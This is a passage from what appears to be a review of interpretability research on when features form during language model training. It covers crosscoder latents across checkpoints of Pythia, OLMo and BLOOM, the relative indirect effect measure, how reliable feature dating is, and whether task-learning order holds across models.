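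These ablations are good evidence that the model uses the latents, but weaker evidence that forming a particular latent caused performance to improve, since the rest of the model also changes between checkpoints.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, make the effect on a task the basis for dating features. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B. For each latent, they estimated how much setting its activation to zero would change the gap between the log probabilities of the wrong and right verb. If $\mathrm{IE}_i^{(t)}$ is this effect at checkpoint *t*, the latent's relative indirect effect (RelIE) is

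$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i^{(t)} = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{(t)}|}{\sum_s |\mathrm{IE}_i^{(s)}|}$$

Effects of 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2 at three checkpoints would give values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The formula ignores signs, so a latent that helps at one checkpoint and hurts equally at another counts as equally important at both.

To test the measure, they removed the top latents one at a time and compared the damage at two checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, the ratio of damage between the checkpoints had an average rank correlation of 0.95 with RelIE and 0.79 with relative decoder norms. RelIE had an advantage because it approximates the effect the test measures, so the result for norms is more informative. It suggests that norms are a decent but looser guide to when a feature matters for a task.

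### From word endings to grammar

The main Pythia-1B comparison uses checkpoints after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens. The first two correspond to about steps 500 and 2,000, so they lie on either side of the point where Ge and colleagues saw most features begin to form. The table gives the RelIE of some of the most important latents for subject–verb agreement:

| What the latent fires on | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
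| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The word ending "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Bayazit and colleagues conclude that detectors for particular tokens give way to more abstract grammatical ones. Their full list of 24 latents broadly supports this. Of the seven that matter substantially at 1 billion tokens, four respond to a particular word or ending, and none of the other 17 does. But only three of the nine latents specific to the last checkpoint fire on grammatical or semantic classes of words. Three others fire on names and two on newlines, and one has no clear meaning.

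The model's agreement accuracy had already levelled off at over 90% by 4 billion tokens, so the features behind that accuracy kept changing long after it had stopped improving. The researchers described the latents without seeing their RelIE values, which makes it less likely that they read the trend into the descriptions.

Bayazit and colleagues counted how many of the ten most important latents each pair of languages shared in BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model. For English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, this overlap fell slightly between 6 billion and 55 billion training tokens, then rose between 55 billion and 341 billion. Inaba and colleagues saw a similar fall and recovery in their Japanese and English model. Bayazit and colleagues attribute the rise to shared grammar, but their lists of latents give reason to doubt this. At least seven of the latents specific to the last checkpoint appear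 in both the English and French lists. Two of these detect punctuation or brackets, and the other five have no description.

### How reliable are the dates?

Bayazit and colleagues trained each crosscoder with three seeds and report average reconstruction, sparsity and number of dead latents. The crosscoders worked reasonably well on average, but these figures can't show whether the same latents appeared with all three seeds and formed at the same points in training. Checking that would require matching latents across the three dictionaries.

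Reconstruction was worse at late checkpoints. In the Pythia-1B triplet, replacing the original activations with reconstructions raised prediction loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. Bayazit and colleagues report that crosscoders covering checkpoints further apart in training had more dead latents and somewhat higher loss. But distance may not be the main cause of the higher loss. The increase at the 4-billion-token checkpoint was 0.18 when it was paired with the 1-billion checkpoint and 0.15 when it was paired with the 286-billion one. Early checkpoints also predict text badly even with their original activations, so a poor reconstruction has less room to raise their loss. Whatever the cause, the dictionary misses more structure at the last checkpoint, and features that form late may be missing from the timeline.

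A single feature can also seem to form at several different times. Ge and colleagues found three latents that all fire on long stretches of repeated text, each with a high norm during a different period of training. In dictionaries of every size, almost exactly one such latent was present at each checkpoint after step 2,000, but larger dictionaries had more of them in total. Someone who looked only at the last of the three would conclude that the feature formed late. This splitting mostly affected latents that fire often. It might also explain why, in the agreement task, different latents for the phrase between subject and verb were the most important at different checkpoints.

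The choice of checkpoints matters too. *Learning to Read Out* applies a crosscoder to the rows of the unembedding matrix, instead of activations, at 32 checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, 24% of the features peaked early and then decayed, but leaving out the checkpoints before step 256 reduced that share to 0.02%. Estimates of how many features follow each pattern are therefore hard to interpret without the list of checkpoints used.

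Another problem with dates based on a model's output, like those from RelIE, is that they can be too late, because a feature may form some time before it starts to affect the output. According to *Learning to Read Out*, a linear classifier could identify whether a subject was singular or plural almost perfectly from Pythia-6.9B's final hidden states at step 512, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. The unembedding matrix hadn't yet learned to use the information.

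### Do other models follow the same order?

Models of different sizes seem to change at similar points in training. Ge and colleagues saw the same broad patterns in Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. The unembedding matrices of Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters all reorganized most between steps 512 and about 1,600, and the largest change fell in that window for 20 of 21 dictionaries. In OLMo-2-7B, from another family, the largest change came at a similar fraction of training, but it was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12).

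The Pythia models also share their training text, its order and the early rise in learning rate, which ends at step 1,430. Any of these could produce similar timing. *Learning to Read Out* tested the effect of the learning rate by training several 31-million-parameter models. Halving the length of the early rise didn't change when the median feature in the unembedding matrix peaked, but raising the learning rate for that matrix alone made the median feature peak sooner.

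On the order in which features form, Bayazit and colleagues found a similar but slower move towards grammatical features in OLMo-1B, where some simple latents, such as those for newlines, remained important for longer. No study appears to have matched individual features across model seeds and compared when they form. One could do this by training a crosscoder on each of several Pythia runs with different seeds and matching the latents by activation correlation. Two crosscoders trained on the same run would provide a baseline.

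The closest evidence is about when models learn tasks. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of ten models on 91 simple tasks. The models came from four families and had 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers recorded when each model first reached 80% accuracy on each task. Models learned copying early, then changes of capitalization, then word forms such as plurals, then translation. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 over all 45 pairs and a minimum of 0.64. Two models trained on very different mixtures of text and code had a correlation of 0.87.

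Part of this agreement may reflect only which tasks are hard, because tasks that a model never learned all tied for last in its ranking. The correlations also fell substantially when Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned once a model reached a fixed fraction of its own best score. Liu and colleagues suggest that this measure is misleading for weak models, which can reach a fraction of a very low score without being able to do the task.

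The checkpoints were roughly 20 billion tokens apart, or about 10,000 Pythia steps. Most of the features that begin to form around step 1,000 would therefore have appeared before the second checkpoint, so the shared order in which the models learn tasks mainly describes later training. Two models could also learn the same tasks in the same order using different features.
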